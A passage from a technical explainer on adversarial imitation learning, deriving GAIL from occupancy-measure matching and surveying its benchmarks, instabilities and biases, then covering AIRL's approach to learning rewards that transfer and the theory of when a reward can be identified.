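### From costs to occupancy measures

They let the cost $c(s,a)$ be any function of state and action, and added a regularizer $\psi(c)$, a penalty that favors some cost functions over others. IRL then solves

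$$\max_c \; -\psi(c) + \Big(\min_\pi -H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\Big) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[c]$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy. The inner minimization finds the best learner for a given cost. The outer maximization looks for a cost that the expert keeps low and other policies do not. Three steps turn this into a problem about the policy alone:

1. Describe the policy by its occupancy measure $\rho_\pi$. The expected cost becomes a plain sum, $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$.
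2. Swap the order of the maximization and the minimization. The swap leaves the answer unchanged because the problem is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the cost.
3. Solve for the cost first, which leaves only the policy to choose.

The result is

$$\min_\pi \; -H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E), \qquad \psi^*(x) = \max_c \Big[\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) - \psi(c)\Big]$$

where $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure. The function $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\psi$, and here it measures how far the learner's occupancy measure is from the expert's. Running IRL and then reinforcement learning therefore amounts to bringing the two occupancy measures together while keeping the policy as random as possible.

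Without a regularizer, the maximization can raise the cost without limit at any state-action pair the learner visits more often than the expert does, and lower it without limit at any pair the learner visits less often. The objective stays finite only if the two occupancy measures are identical. The cost of each pair is thus the Lagrange multiplier, or dual variable, for the condition $\rho_\pi(s,a) = \rho_E(s,a)$, just as the feature weights in maximum-entropy IRL were the multipliers for matching feature averages.

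In classic IRL, the reward function acts as a dual variable. The algorithm sets a reward function, solves a whole reinforcement learning problem to see how the learner responds, corrects the reward function and repeats. Optimization textbooks call this dual ascent, and it makes sense when the response is quick to compute, but in IRL that is the slow step.

### One objective, several methods

Different regularizers give different imitation methods. The table lists what each one allows and how it measures the gap between learner and expert.

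| Costs allowed | Gap between learner and expert | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Any cost, without penalty | Infinite unless the occupancy measures are identical | Exact matching |
| Weighted sums of features, with weights of any size | Infinite unless the feature expectations are identical | Maximum causal entropy IRL |
| Weighted sums of features, with a weight vector of length at most 1 | Distance between the feature expectations | Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning |
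| Weighted sums of features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1 | Largest shortfall on any one feature | Syed and Schapire's game and the later linear program |
| Any negative cost, with a penalty that depends on the demonstrations | Jensen–Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures | GAIL |

The apprenticeship learning methods had no entropy term originally, so the table describes versions of them with one added.

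Demonstrations cover only a tiny part of a large environment, so almost every state-action pair has a recorded frequency of zero. A learner that matched these frequencies exactly would have to avoid every pair the expert happened not to show. Apprenticeship learning is practical in large environments, but the chosen features limit how good its results can be.

Ho and Ermon wanted a regularizer that allows any cost function but works with limited data. Theirs is an average over the expert's state-action pairs:

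$$\psi_{GA}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[-c - \log(1 - e^{c})\big], \qquad c < 0$$

The penalty is smallest where the expert's actions cost $\log\tfrac12 \approx -0.69$, and it grows without limit as their cost approaches zero. A cost function must therefore rate the expert's actions as clearly good. Now write the cost as $c = \log D$, with $D$ between 0 and 1. Two terms in the conjugate cancel, leaving

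$$\psi_{GA}^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E) = \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log(1 - D(s,a))]$$

This is the standard objective for training a classifier, where $D(s,a)$ is the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. That classifier is the discriminator. (Many later papers let $D$ stand for the probability that the pair came from the expert, which swaps $D$ and $1-D$ in every formula.) The best possible discriminator is

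$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a) + \rho_E(s,a)}$$

Substituting the optimal discriminator back into the objective gives, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence compares each measure with the average of the two and is zero only when they are equal. It can therefore detect any difference in behavior, whereas a gap between feature averages can miss some differences.

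The mathematics guarantees exact imitation with an ideal discriminator and unlimited data, but with only a handful of demonstrations an ideal discriminator would be useless. In a continuous environment, the learner never returns to exactly the same state that the expert recorded, so an unrestricted classifier could memorize the expert's state-action pairs and output $D = 1$ for everything else. Every action of the learner would then have a cost of $\log 1 = 0$, which gives it no indication of how to improve. In practice, GAIL relies on the limits of a small neural network, which gives similar outputs for similar states, so the cost falls as the learner's behavior gets closer to the expert's.

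### The training loop

GAIL borrows its training procedure from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 for producing realistic images. One network makes images, another tries to tell them from real photographs, and each improves against the other. In GAIL, the policy takes the place of the image maker. After starting with a random policy and a random discriminator, the algorithm repeats three steps:

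1. The learner runs its current policy and records the state-action pairs.
2. The discriminator takes one gradient step that raises its output on those pairs and lowers it on the expert's.
3. The policy takes one step toward lower total cost, using $\log D(s,a)$ as the cost of each action.

In the third step, the learner adds up the costs that followed each action until the end of the rollout and makes actions with a low total more likely. It does this with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. The limit matters because the estimates from a batch of rollouts are noisy.

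GAIL replaces the inner loop of classic IRL with this single policy step. The simulator only has to produce rollouts from the start state, as in guided cost learning. The discriminator needs samples of the learner's behavior and the policy step needs the costs along each rollout, so neither requires transition probabilities, resets to chosen states or new queries to the expert. Unlike guided cost learning, GAIL does not use local models of the dynamics, which save rollouts when they are accurate.

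### The commuter's routes under a discriminator

For the commuter, who took the highway on six trips out of ten and the other two routes on two trips each, suppose that the learner starts by choosing uniformly. The best discriminator gives

$$D(\text{highway}) = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + 0.6} \approx 0.36, \qquad D(\text{streets}) = D(\text{mixed}) = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + 0.2} = 0.625$$

The costs are the logarithms of these outputs, −1.03 for the highway and −0.47 for each of the other routes. The highway has the lower cost, so the learner takes it more often. When the learner's split reaches 40%, 30% and 30%, the costs are −0.92 and −0.51, and the gap has narrowed from 0.56 to 0.41. At 60%, 20% and 20%, every output is one half, and training stops because every route has the same cost, −0.69.

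Maximum-entropy IRL assigned the mixed route a probability of 29% because it used only two road features. GAIL is not limited to those features, so it reproduces how often the commuter took each route. When each trip involves a single decision, behavioral cloning gives exactly the same answer without a simulator, because the observed frequencies are also the ones that fit the data best.

### Nine control tasks

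Ho and Ermon tested GAIL in 2016 on nine control tasks. Three were small, classic tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The other six used simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics engine, from a two-jointed arm called Reacher to a humanoid with 376 state variables and 17 action variables. Ho and Ermon used TRPO to train an expert policy on each task's true cost. Each demonstration contained only about 50 state-action pairs.

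The experiments compared GAIL with behavioral cloning and with methods that combined the linear costs of apprenticeship learning with neural-network policies and TRPO. These combined methods used the same number of environment steps as GAIL. The table gives the average total reward on each MuJoCo task for the smallest number of demonstrations. "Feature matching" is the combined method based on Abbeel and Ng.

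| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioral cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 4 | −11 | Not tested | −67 | −4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

GAIL matched the expert on HalfCheetah with about 200 recorded actions, while behavioral cloning did worse than random movement. With 25 demonstrations, cloning scored 3,719 on the same task. Feature matching did as well as GAIL on Hopper but far worse than random movement on Ant, which fits the view that linear costs work only when the features suit the task.

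Reacher is the exception. With four demonstrations, GAIL scored worse than a random policy, which averages −43. A small entropy bonus improved GAIL's score to −32, still well behind behavioral cloning. With 11 demonstrations the two methods were about equal, and with 18 cloning was slightly ahead.

GAIL's advantage over cloning is partly a product of the test, because the researchers thinned out the demonstrations. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure as keeping every twentieth step to make imitation harder, and reports that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it has the full trajectories. Four complete recordings of a 1,000-step run would provide 4,000 actions to copy.

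The averages for the five walking and running bodies come from 50 rollouts of one trained policy per setting, so they give little evidence of how reliably a method trains. Those for Reacher and the classic tasks cover seven training runs. Cloning's score on Walker fell from 5,947 with 11 demonstrations to 1,264 with 18, which is hard to explain except by luck in training.

Later experiments have confirmed that adversarial methods can imitate long runs from very little data. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, based on tasks where a wrong action leads to a state with no further reward, as when a robot falls over. To match the states the expert visits later in the run, the learner has to choose actions that keep those states within reach. This can lead it to the right action even in a state missing from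 the demonstrations. Cloning lacks this guidance because it fits each step separately. The advantage disappears when states have no connection to each other. The analysis covers a simplified method with a finite number of states, so it explains how GAIL could succeed but does not prove that it will.

### Twenty-five million steps

GAIL needed so few demonstrations because it used the simulator heavily. For HalfCheetah, it ran 500 iterations of 50,000 environment steps, or 25 million in total, which is 125,000 steps for each recorded expert action. Humanoid took 1,500 iterations and 75 million steps, Reacher took 10 million steps, and the pole on a cart took 1.5 million.

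Ho and Ermon acknowledge that GAIL "is not particularly sample efficient in terms of environment interaction". It needed about as many steps as TRPO had needed to train the expert from the true cost. The engineer did not have to write a reward, but the learner still had to solve a full reinforcement learning problem. Ho and Ermon expected learning to be considerably faster if it started from a policy trained by behavioral cloning.

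A physical robot that takes 50 steps a second would need nearly six days of nonstop running to complete 25 million steps. Simulation has become much faster. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) reports 20 million reinforcement learning steps in about 12 minutes on one graphics card, in a simulator of a tabletop game. Algorithms that reuse old rollouts have also cut the number of steps needed by a factor of about ten.

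### Why training can swing back and forth

GAIL changes the reward while the learner is still responding to it, whereas classic IRL solves a fixed problem after each change to the reward. Critics have long regarded this changing reward as GAIL's main weakness.

In the commuter example, the learner can fail if it changes its policy too quickly. Under the first set of costs, the lowest-cost policy is to take the highway every day. If the learner switches to that policy all at once, the best discriminator outputs 0.625 for the highway and 0 for the two routes the learner no longer takes. The costs of those two routes then fall without limit, so the learner stops taking the highway. It can keep jumping between routes forever, whereas the small steps described earlier lead straight to the answer.

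A discriminator that learns too fast can become overconfident early in training and give near-perfect scores to poor behavior, according to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*. GAIL's reward, $-\log D$, has no upper limit. An output of 0.01 earns 4.6, and an output of 0.0001 earns 9.2. A discriminator can also learn too slowly. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that with only one discriminator update per policy step, the discriminator can fall behind the policy, which then exploits its errors. The suggested remedies are extra discriminator updates, a store of older samples and a cap on the reward.

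Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, model the policy and the discriminator as a pair of differential equations and prove that GAIL with an entropy bonus cannot settle at the expert's policy, even with unlimited data. In the commuter example, when the learner matches the expert, the discriminator scores all routes equally, so only the entropy bonus still affects the policy. With an entropy weight of 0.1, the learner drifts from the expert's 60%, 20% and 20% and settles at about 55.5%, 22.2% and 22.2%.

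This theorem shows only that the entropy bonus biases the learner away from the expert, which need not cause oscillation. Luo and colleagues also show that the expert's policy becomes a resting point again when the entropy weight is zero, and Ho and Ermon used a weight of zero on every task except Reacher.

Experiments give more direct evidence of oscillation. In tests with a later version of GAIL that reuses old rollouts, returns on Walker swung throughout training, and returns on Reacher spiked even after reaching the expert's level. Luo and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the discriminator's output toward one half. It reduced the swings more than threefold on Walker and about tenfold on Ant, and Hopper converged five times as fast. Applied to the original GAIL, the penalty raised the final score on Ant from 2,087 to 2,411, against 2,408 for the expert, and reduced the standard deviation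 from 187 to 21. On the other four bodies in that comparison, the original already came close to the expert, so the main benefit was consistency. The stability proof covers a simplified one-step problem with a second penalty, on the policy, that can't be computed without knowing the expert's policy.

### A reward for staying alive

Kostrikov and colleagues found a flaw that would remain even if training were perfectly stable. Because the reward $-\log D$ is never negative, an additional step never lowers the learner's total reward.

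In one example task, the expert goes from a first room to a second room and then to a goal, where the run ends. A learner goes to the second room, returns to the first, and then follows the expert's route. An optimal discriminator gives a reward of 0.69 for entering the second room, 1.10 for reaching the goal and nothing for going back, since the expert never did that. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour earns 2.44 in total and the expert's route only 1.78, because the learner is rewarded twice for entering the second room. This gives the learner an incentive to delay reaching the goal.

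The same flaw helps on tasks where longer runs are better. In Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, the run ends early if the robot falls, so any positive reward encourages the learner to stay upright, even if the discriminator has learned nothing about the expert. Using $\log(1-D)$ as the reward has the opposite effect. Because it is always negative, the learner may learn to end the run quickly.

Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by treating the end of a run as a separate state, for which the discriminator learns a reward. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tested the correction on tasks whose runs vary in length. GAIL's reward did much better than the alternatives without the correction but lost that advantage once it was applied. They conclude that the bias had driven much of the learning. This casts some doubt on the early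 scores for the four robots that can fall. HalfCheetah runs always have the same length, so its result is cleaner evidence of imitation.

### How much the details matter

Orsini and colleagues also ran the largest test of whether adversarial imitation depends on implementation. They trained more than 500,000 learners on ten tasks, with 11 demonstrations per task, while varying over 50 design choices. One of the most influential choices was whether and how to rescale the observations to a common range. It often mattered more than the reward formula or the reinforcement learning algorithm, and the best setting differed between tasks.

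The discriminator was also sensitive to tuning. Without a regularizer to constrain the network, it did best with a learning rate of about one millionth, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. Such regularizers stop the discriminator from fitting the data too closely, and are separate from the cost regularizer $\psi$. With a good configuration, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant needed no discriminator regularizer, and the learning curves averaged over 30 training runs were excellent. Tuning can therefore prevent instability on these standard tasks.

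The tuning may not carry over to human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues used human demonstrations for two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand. In these tasks, the discriminator needed stronger regularization and worked better without the expert's actions as input. GAIL's original reward beat the log-odds reward, which had been best with computer-generated experts. A possible reason is that Jensen–Shannon divergence puts a finite limit on the penalty for failing to match the expert, which helps when a perfect match is impossible. It may have been impossible here because the people stopped whenever they thought the task was done, while every run of the learner lasted exactly 200 steps. Two tasks are too few to establish whether the tuning carries over, but most studies have tested imitation only on demonstrations from trained policies.

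Orsini and colleagues also tried starting from a cloned policy, as Ho and Ermon had recommended, and found little overall gain on most tasks. The cloned policy usually got worse soon after training began, because its first updates relied on an untrained discriminator and untrained value estimates.

In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) gave seven methods the same tuning budget on four simulated bodies, and their results were less favorable to GAIL. It scored −863 on HalfCheetah, where behavioral cloning scored 509, and 13 on Hopper, where cloning scored 1,006. The most reliable method replaced the learned discriminator with a fixed measure of similarity between state-action pairs, but it used more than 10 gigabytes of memory. They recommend trying non-adversarial methods first.

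Their test differed from the original in ways that favored cloning. The demonstration datasets held a million steps before thinning and about 50,000 recorded actions after it, compared with Ho and Ermon's 200. They also replaced GAIL's reward and its reinforcement learning algorithm, TRPO. The new algorithm could not match the demonstrators on Walker even when it trained on the true reward. The results are good evidence that GAIL is hard to set up, but weaker evidence of how well it can work with few demonstrations.

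Adding a second goal to imitation means also tuning how much weight each goal gets. *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (2026) compares ways of training a racing policy to be both fast and close to the demonstrations. An adversarial reward gave the closest imitation among the alternatives, but changing its weight did not effectively control the balance between imitation and speed.

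### Reshaping the reward or removing the contest

Most attempts to stabilize GAIL have changed the discriminator. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, changed the formula that turns its output into a reward. A language model proposed and recombined 200 candidate formulas over three hours, and the search kept those whose trained policies came closest to the expert in a small arcade game. If $x$ is the logarithm of $\rho_E/\rho_\pi$, the winner was

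$$r(x) = \tfrac12\,\text{sigmoid}(x)\,[\tanh(x) + 1]$$

The new formula's reward always lies between 0 and 1, unlike GAIL's, and is much lower for bad behavior. At $x = -2$, which is typical of a nearly random policy, GAIL gives 18% of the reward it gives for behavior that is equally common in learner and expert. The new formula gives less than 1%. Chirra and colleagues suggest that GAIL's relatively high rewards for poor actions make its signal noisy.

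The new reward beat GAIL on most measures in other games and on simulated robots, but the results also depended heavily on the regularizer. The table gives average scores over three arcade games, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

| Discriminator regularizer | GAIL | Discovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
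| Spectral normalization | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Spectral normalization, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, was the best regularizer overall in the study by Orsini and colleagues but the worst for GAIL here, by a wide margin. The studies used different tasks and settings, so their results do not contradict each other, but a practitioner who chooses a regularizer based on one study could fail on the other's tasks.

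Smooth training doesn't guarantee a good policy either. In November 2026, Sohm and colleagues applied GAIL to Klask, a two-player game in which magnets under the board move pegs that strike a ball. The discriminator's loss stayed steady at about 0.68, yet the learner played passively and drifted to the center. A discriminator that gives every sample even odds would have a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, as would one facing a perfect imitator, so a loss near that value can mean either that the imitation succeeded or that the discriminator learned very little.

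When Sohm and colleagues varied only the distance between peg and ball, the discriminator correctly scored positions nearer the ball as more expert-like, but its output ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52. They caution against treating this as a basic limit of GAIL. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 meters per second, while the learner could command 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator may have told them apart by speed, which would have left little training signal for learning other differences.

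Other researchers have abandoned the contest between policy and discriminator. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute both the heavy computation and the instability of IRL to alternating between reward and policy updates. They start from the maximum-entropy relation $\log\pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Since $V$ does not depend on the action, a small change in the action changes $\log\pi$ and $Q$ by the same amount. A diffusion policy, a form of cloning that refines random noise into an action, learns these changes from the demonstrations. The researchers use them to recover $Q$, then $V$, and finally the reward, training each part once.

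On four groups of tasks, including a simulated kitchen and a robotic hand, the method ran two to three times as fast as the fastest competing methods in most settings and recovered rewards about as well or better. It takes no environment steps, but it assumes that the expert follows the maximum-entropy formula, and the learner never practices in states outside the recorded data. Earlier non-adversarial methods have had mixed results, and Chirra and colleagues note that adversarial ones often do as well or better and adapt more easily to demonstrations that lack the expert's actions.

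## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and rewards that transfer

Successful GAIL training produces a policy but no reusable reward. Once the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs one half for every state-action pair. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no reward can be extracted from it. In the commuter example, all three routes ended with the same cost, so training a new learner on those costs would not teach it to prefer the highway.

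Stopping training early doesn't solve the problem, because an unfinished discriminator compares the expert with one half-trained policy, so its output reflects that policy's faults as well as the expert's goals. The finished policy can be reused only where the same actions still work. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to learn a reward that can train a new policy after the environment changes.

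### Building the policy into the discriminator

AIRL alternates between training a classifier and improving a policy, as GAIL does, but its discriminator has a fixed form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $D$ is the probability that the pair came from the expert, the reverse of Ho and Ermon's convention. The algorithm fills in the learner's own action probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$, so training the discriminator only changes $f$. The policy then receives the reward

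$$\log D - \log(1 - D) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Averaged over rollouts, the last term is the policy's entropy. The learner is therefore solving a maximum-entropy problem with $f$ as its reward.

At convergence the discriminator's output is still one half everywhere, but this now requires $e^{f(s,a)} = \pi_E(a \mid s)$, so $f$ is the logarithm of the expert's action probability. For the commuter, $f$ is −0.51 for the highway and −1.61 for each of the other routes. A new learner that maximizes $f$ plus entropy would recover the 60%, 20% and 20% split.

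An earlier proposal applied a discriminator of this form to whole trajectories. When Fu and colleagues tried it, the discriminator overfitted easily, and the method worked only on the simplest of four control tasks. AIRL, which classifies single state-action pairs, imitated about as well as GAIL on all four tasks, with 50 demonstrations for each.

In a task with many steps, the logarithm of the expert's action probability equals the action's advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. The advantage is a valid reward in the training environment, but it depends on where each action leads in that environment.

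### Shaping under changed dynamics

Shaping adds a bonus based on a potential $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, these bonuses cancel out over a detour, so shaping never changes the optimal policy as long as the bonus depends on the state the agent actually reaches. This guarantee can fail when a learner stores the bonus as a reward for the action.

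Fu and colleagues give a three-state example, which we can picture as a hall with two buttons. Button $a$ sends the agent to room A, button $b$ sends it to room B, and the agent returns to the hall from either room. Room A is worth 1 and room B is worth −1. In the table, we add shaping with a potential of 0 for the hall, 1 for room A and −1 for room B, without discounting.

| Step | True reward | Bonus | Shaped reward |
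|---|---|---|---|
| Press $a$, go to room A | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Return from room A | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Press $b$, go to room B | 0 | −1 − 0 = −1 | −1 |
| Return from room B | −1 | 0 − (−1) = 1 | 0 |

Under either reward, a round trip is worth 1 through room A and −1 through room B, so the agent presses $a$. If someone then swaps the wiring of the buttons, $a$ leads to room B, but a learner that has stored the shaped reward still gets 1 for pressing it. Over ten trips, this learner collects a true reward of −10, while a learner with the true reward presses $b$ and collects 10.

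### Separating the reward from the shaping

To prevent this, the full version of AIRL splits $f$ into two learned functions:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The function $g$ is the reward to keep. It depends only on the state, so it cannot attach a value to a button. The function $h$ absorbs the shaping, and the user discards it after training. If every action has a certain outcome and the true reward depends only on the state, the expert's advantage has the same form:

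$$A^*(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

Matching the two expressions suggests that $g$ equals the true reward and $h$ equals the value function. Fu and colleagues prove that both equalities hold, up to a constant, if the discriminator reaches its optimum and the environment is decomposable. An environment is decomposable if a chain of links connects every pair of states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

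The hall example fails this test. The hall can lead to either room, which links the rooms to each other, but no state can lead to both the hall and a room. Every run therefore alternates between the hall and a room. If we add 1 to the hall's reward and subtract 1 from each room's, the total reward for each round trip stays the same. The hall's reward is then 1, room A's is 0 and room B's is −2, and the best policy is unchanged.

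If a new environment lets the agent stay in one place, this altered reward would make it wait in the hall forever, while the true reward would make it wait in room A. Letting the agent stay in place during training would link all the states and rule out the altered reward.

### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random environments with 16 states. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant and led to optimal behavior after they replaced the dynamics. A version whose reward also depended on the action learned the advantage instead, and it did only slightly better than random under the new dynamics.

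The next experiments used continuous control. In one task, a point had to go left around a wall to reach a goal, but at test time the wall forced it to go right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. The state-action version rewarded the old path, which was now blocked.

The other task started with a four-legged "ant" that ran forward. At test time, the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives average scores over five runs.

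| Method | What transfers to the new body | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Policy | −58.8 |
| Whole-trajectory method, state-only | Reward | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-only | Reward | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | | 315.5 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs, which earned 41% of the score achieved with the true reward. GAIL's policy failed to move forward.

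The comparison with GAIL is uneven because GAIL's policy was not trained in the new body. Retraining on a recovered reward requires the new environment or a simulator of it, since a reward scores states but doesn't specify how to reach them. The state-action version's failure in the maze is better evidence for the state-only restriction, because its policy was trained in the new maze.

AIRL also uses the original simulator heavily. In later experiments, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024, *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) treated the reward as learned after 4 million environment steps in the maze and 9 million with the ant. Training the new policy takes more steps.

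### Does AIRL recover the true reward?

Many true rewards depend on actions, so the theorem does not cover them. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that rewards for walking usually include a penalty for large movements, which a state-only reward cannot express. In the original experiments, AIRL scored 1,840 on Half-Cheetah with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one. Qureshi and colleagues propose a state-action reward with a different shaping term, based on how much influence the agent has over its future, and report better transfer. But Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on state, the learned reward must also depend only on state to give the right policy under all dynamics.

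Other researchers have found poor transfer even on standard tests. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that one altered ant failed to relearn its task, and suggests that the leg lengths in the original experiment may have made transfer easier. Zeng and colleagues left AIRL out of their results table because its training was unstable.

Zhang and colleagues blame the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL. Several of the disappointing tests used soft actor-critic, which adds an entropy bonus to the reward. If the expert was not pursuing that bonus, the learned reward must include a compensating term that depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the training dynamics. Zhang and colleagues learned the reward with proximal policy optimization, whose objective lacks the bonus, and used soft actor-critic only in the new environment. Across three maze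 changes and two altered ants, this combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. Rewards learned with soft actor-critic transferred poorly. Their explanation would not apply to an expert that maximizes reward plus entropy, the kind Fu and colleagues assume.

The theory has a gap when actions have random outcomes. Zhang and colleagues describe a state that leads to itself or to either of two dead ends with equal probability. All three states are linked, but because chance alone decides the next state, the expert's behavior constrains only the average of their potentials, not the individual values. This example contradicts a more general theorem in the original paper, but not the result for AIRL itself, which assumes deterministic outcomes.

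Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace decomposability with a condition on the matrix $P$ of next-state probabilities under the expert's policy. The rank of $P - I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, must be one less than the number of states. They show that large random transition matrices almost always satisfy this condition, and conclude that poor transfer comes from training and not from AIRL's design. However, the condition cannot guarantee recovery of the reward, because the hall and its two rooms satisfy it and a state-only reward there can still be wrong by more than a constant.

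The theorem also assumes a perfectly trained discriminator. In practice, Fu and colleagues found that the final reward can lose the signal it gave earlier policies, which makes it hard to train a new policy from scratch. They reduced the problem by training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations.

### Taxi routes in Shanghai

Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, used AIRL to predict taxi drivers' routes in Shanghai. Their data came from 10,609 taxis over six days in April 2015. They kept only trips of at least 15 road links in one part of the city, which left 24,470 trips on a network of 712 links.

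Maximum-entropy IRL would need a backward pass for every destination. AIRL learns from simulated trips instead, but in the standard version these trips often looped and never arrived, probably because the reward didn't depend on the destination. Zhao and Liang solved this by adding features such as the shortest distance from the current link to the destination. Their method doesn't need value iteration, but it still relies on some planning, since Dijkstra's algorithm computes those distances in advance.

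The study compared AIRL with GAIL, behavioral cloning and several standard route-choice models, using 100, 1,000 or 10,000 training trips. AIRL's predictions were consistently closest to the drivers' routes, though its lead over GAIL was small. For destinations absent from the training data, AIRL beat the standard models with only 100 trips. Cloning did much worse with 100 or 1,000 trips but nearly caught up when trained on 10,000.

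These gains took a lot of computation. The table gives times in seconds with 10,000 training trips. Recursive logit, a route-choice model closely related to maximum-entropy IRL, computes its values by solving linear equations.

| Method | Preparing features | Training | Generating test routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive logit | 0 | 239 | 4.1 |
| Behavioral cloning | 3,840 | 11,487 | 1.6 |
| GAIL | 3,840 | 18,271 | 1.6 |
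| AIRL | 3,840 | 18,307 | 1.5 |

On a network this small, avoiding value iteration saved no training time. AIRL ran for 3,000 iterations of 8,192 simulated moves each, about 25 million moves in total. Zhao and Liang argue that a planner trains the model once and can then use it to generate routes many times.

The study is stronger evidence that AIRL predicts drivers' behavior than that it recovers their true preferences. The learned reward depends on the driver's action and the destination, so the theorem for state-only rewards does not apply. The test on new destinations kept the same roads and reused the trained policy instead of training a new one on the learned reward.

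### What one environment can determine

If the expert maximizes reward plus entropy, we can write down every reward that explains a given policy. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula for a task with a fixed number of steps:

$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

The function $\nu$ can be anything, as long as it is zero at the end. With 100 states and four actions, each time step has 400 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1, so 100 values remain undetermined. More demonstrations improve the estimate of $\pi$ but do not determine those values, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous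 states and actions, and adds that the data cannot determine rewards for state-action pairs that the expert never reaches.

Assuming a state-only reward removes the freedom in some environments but not others. According to the lecture note, the assumption works exactly when only constant potentials give every action the same average bonus over next states. The hall example fails this condition because a potential that is equal in the two rooms but different in the hall gives both buttons the same bonus.

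### What several environments add

Watching the expert under both wirings of the buttons would distinguish a reward for pressing $a$ from a reward for being in room A. The expert presses $a$ under the original wiring and $b$ after the swap, and only the room reward explains both choices. Neither wiring shows whether the hall itself is rewarding, because every run still alternates between the hall and a room. An environment that lets the expert stay in place would show that.

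A second expert with the same reward adds information only if its environment has different dynamics. In the same environment, both experts would follow the same maximum-entropy policy, so the second would only provide more samples of it.

Research since 2021 has shown that two environments can be enough to determine a reward up to a constant, if their dynamics differ enough. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that demonstrations from suitably different environments guarantee transfer even when they don't fully determine the reward. The choice of teaching environment also matters. In an example from *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), a reward taught in one environment worked in a second, but teaching only in the second left the reward too ambiguous for the first.

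### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned that choice into an algorithm. It suits cases where changing the environment is cheap and demonstrations are expensive, such as a robotics lab that can easily vary an object's weight. The learner has a fixed set of environments and asks for demonstrations in two phases:

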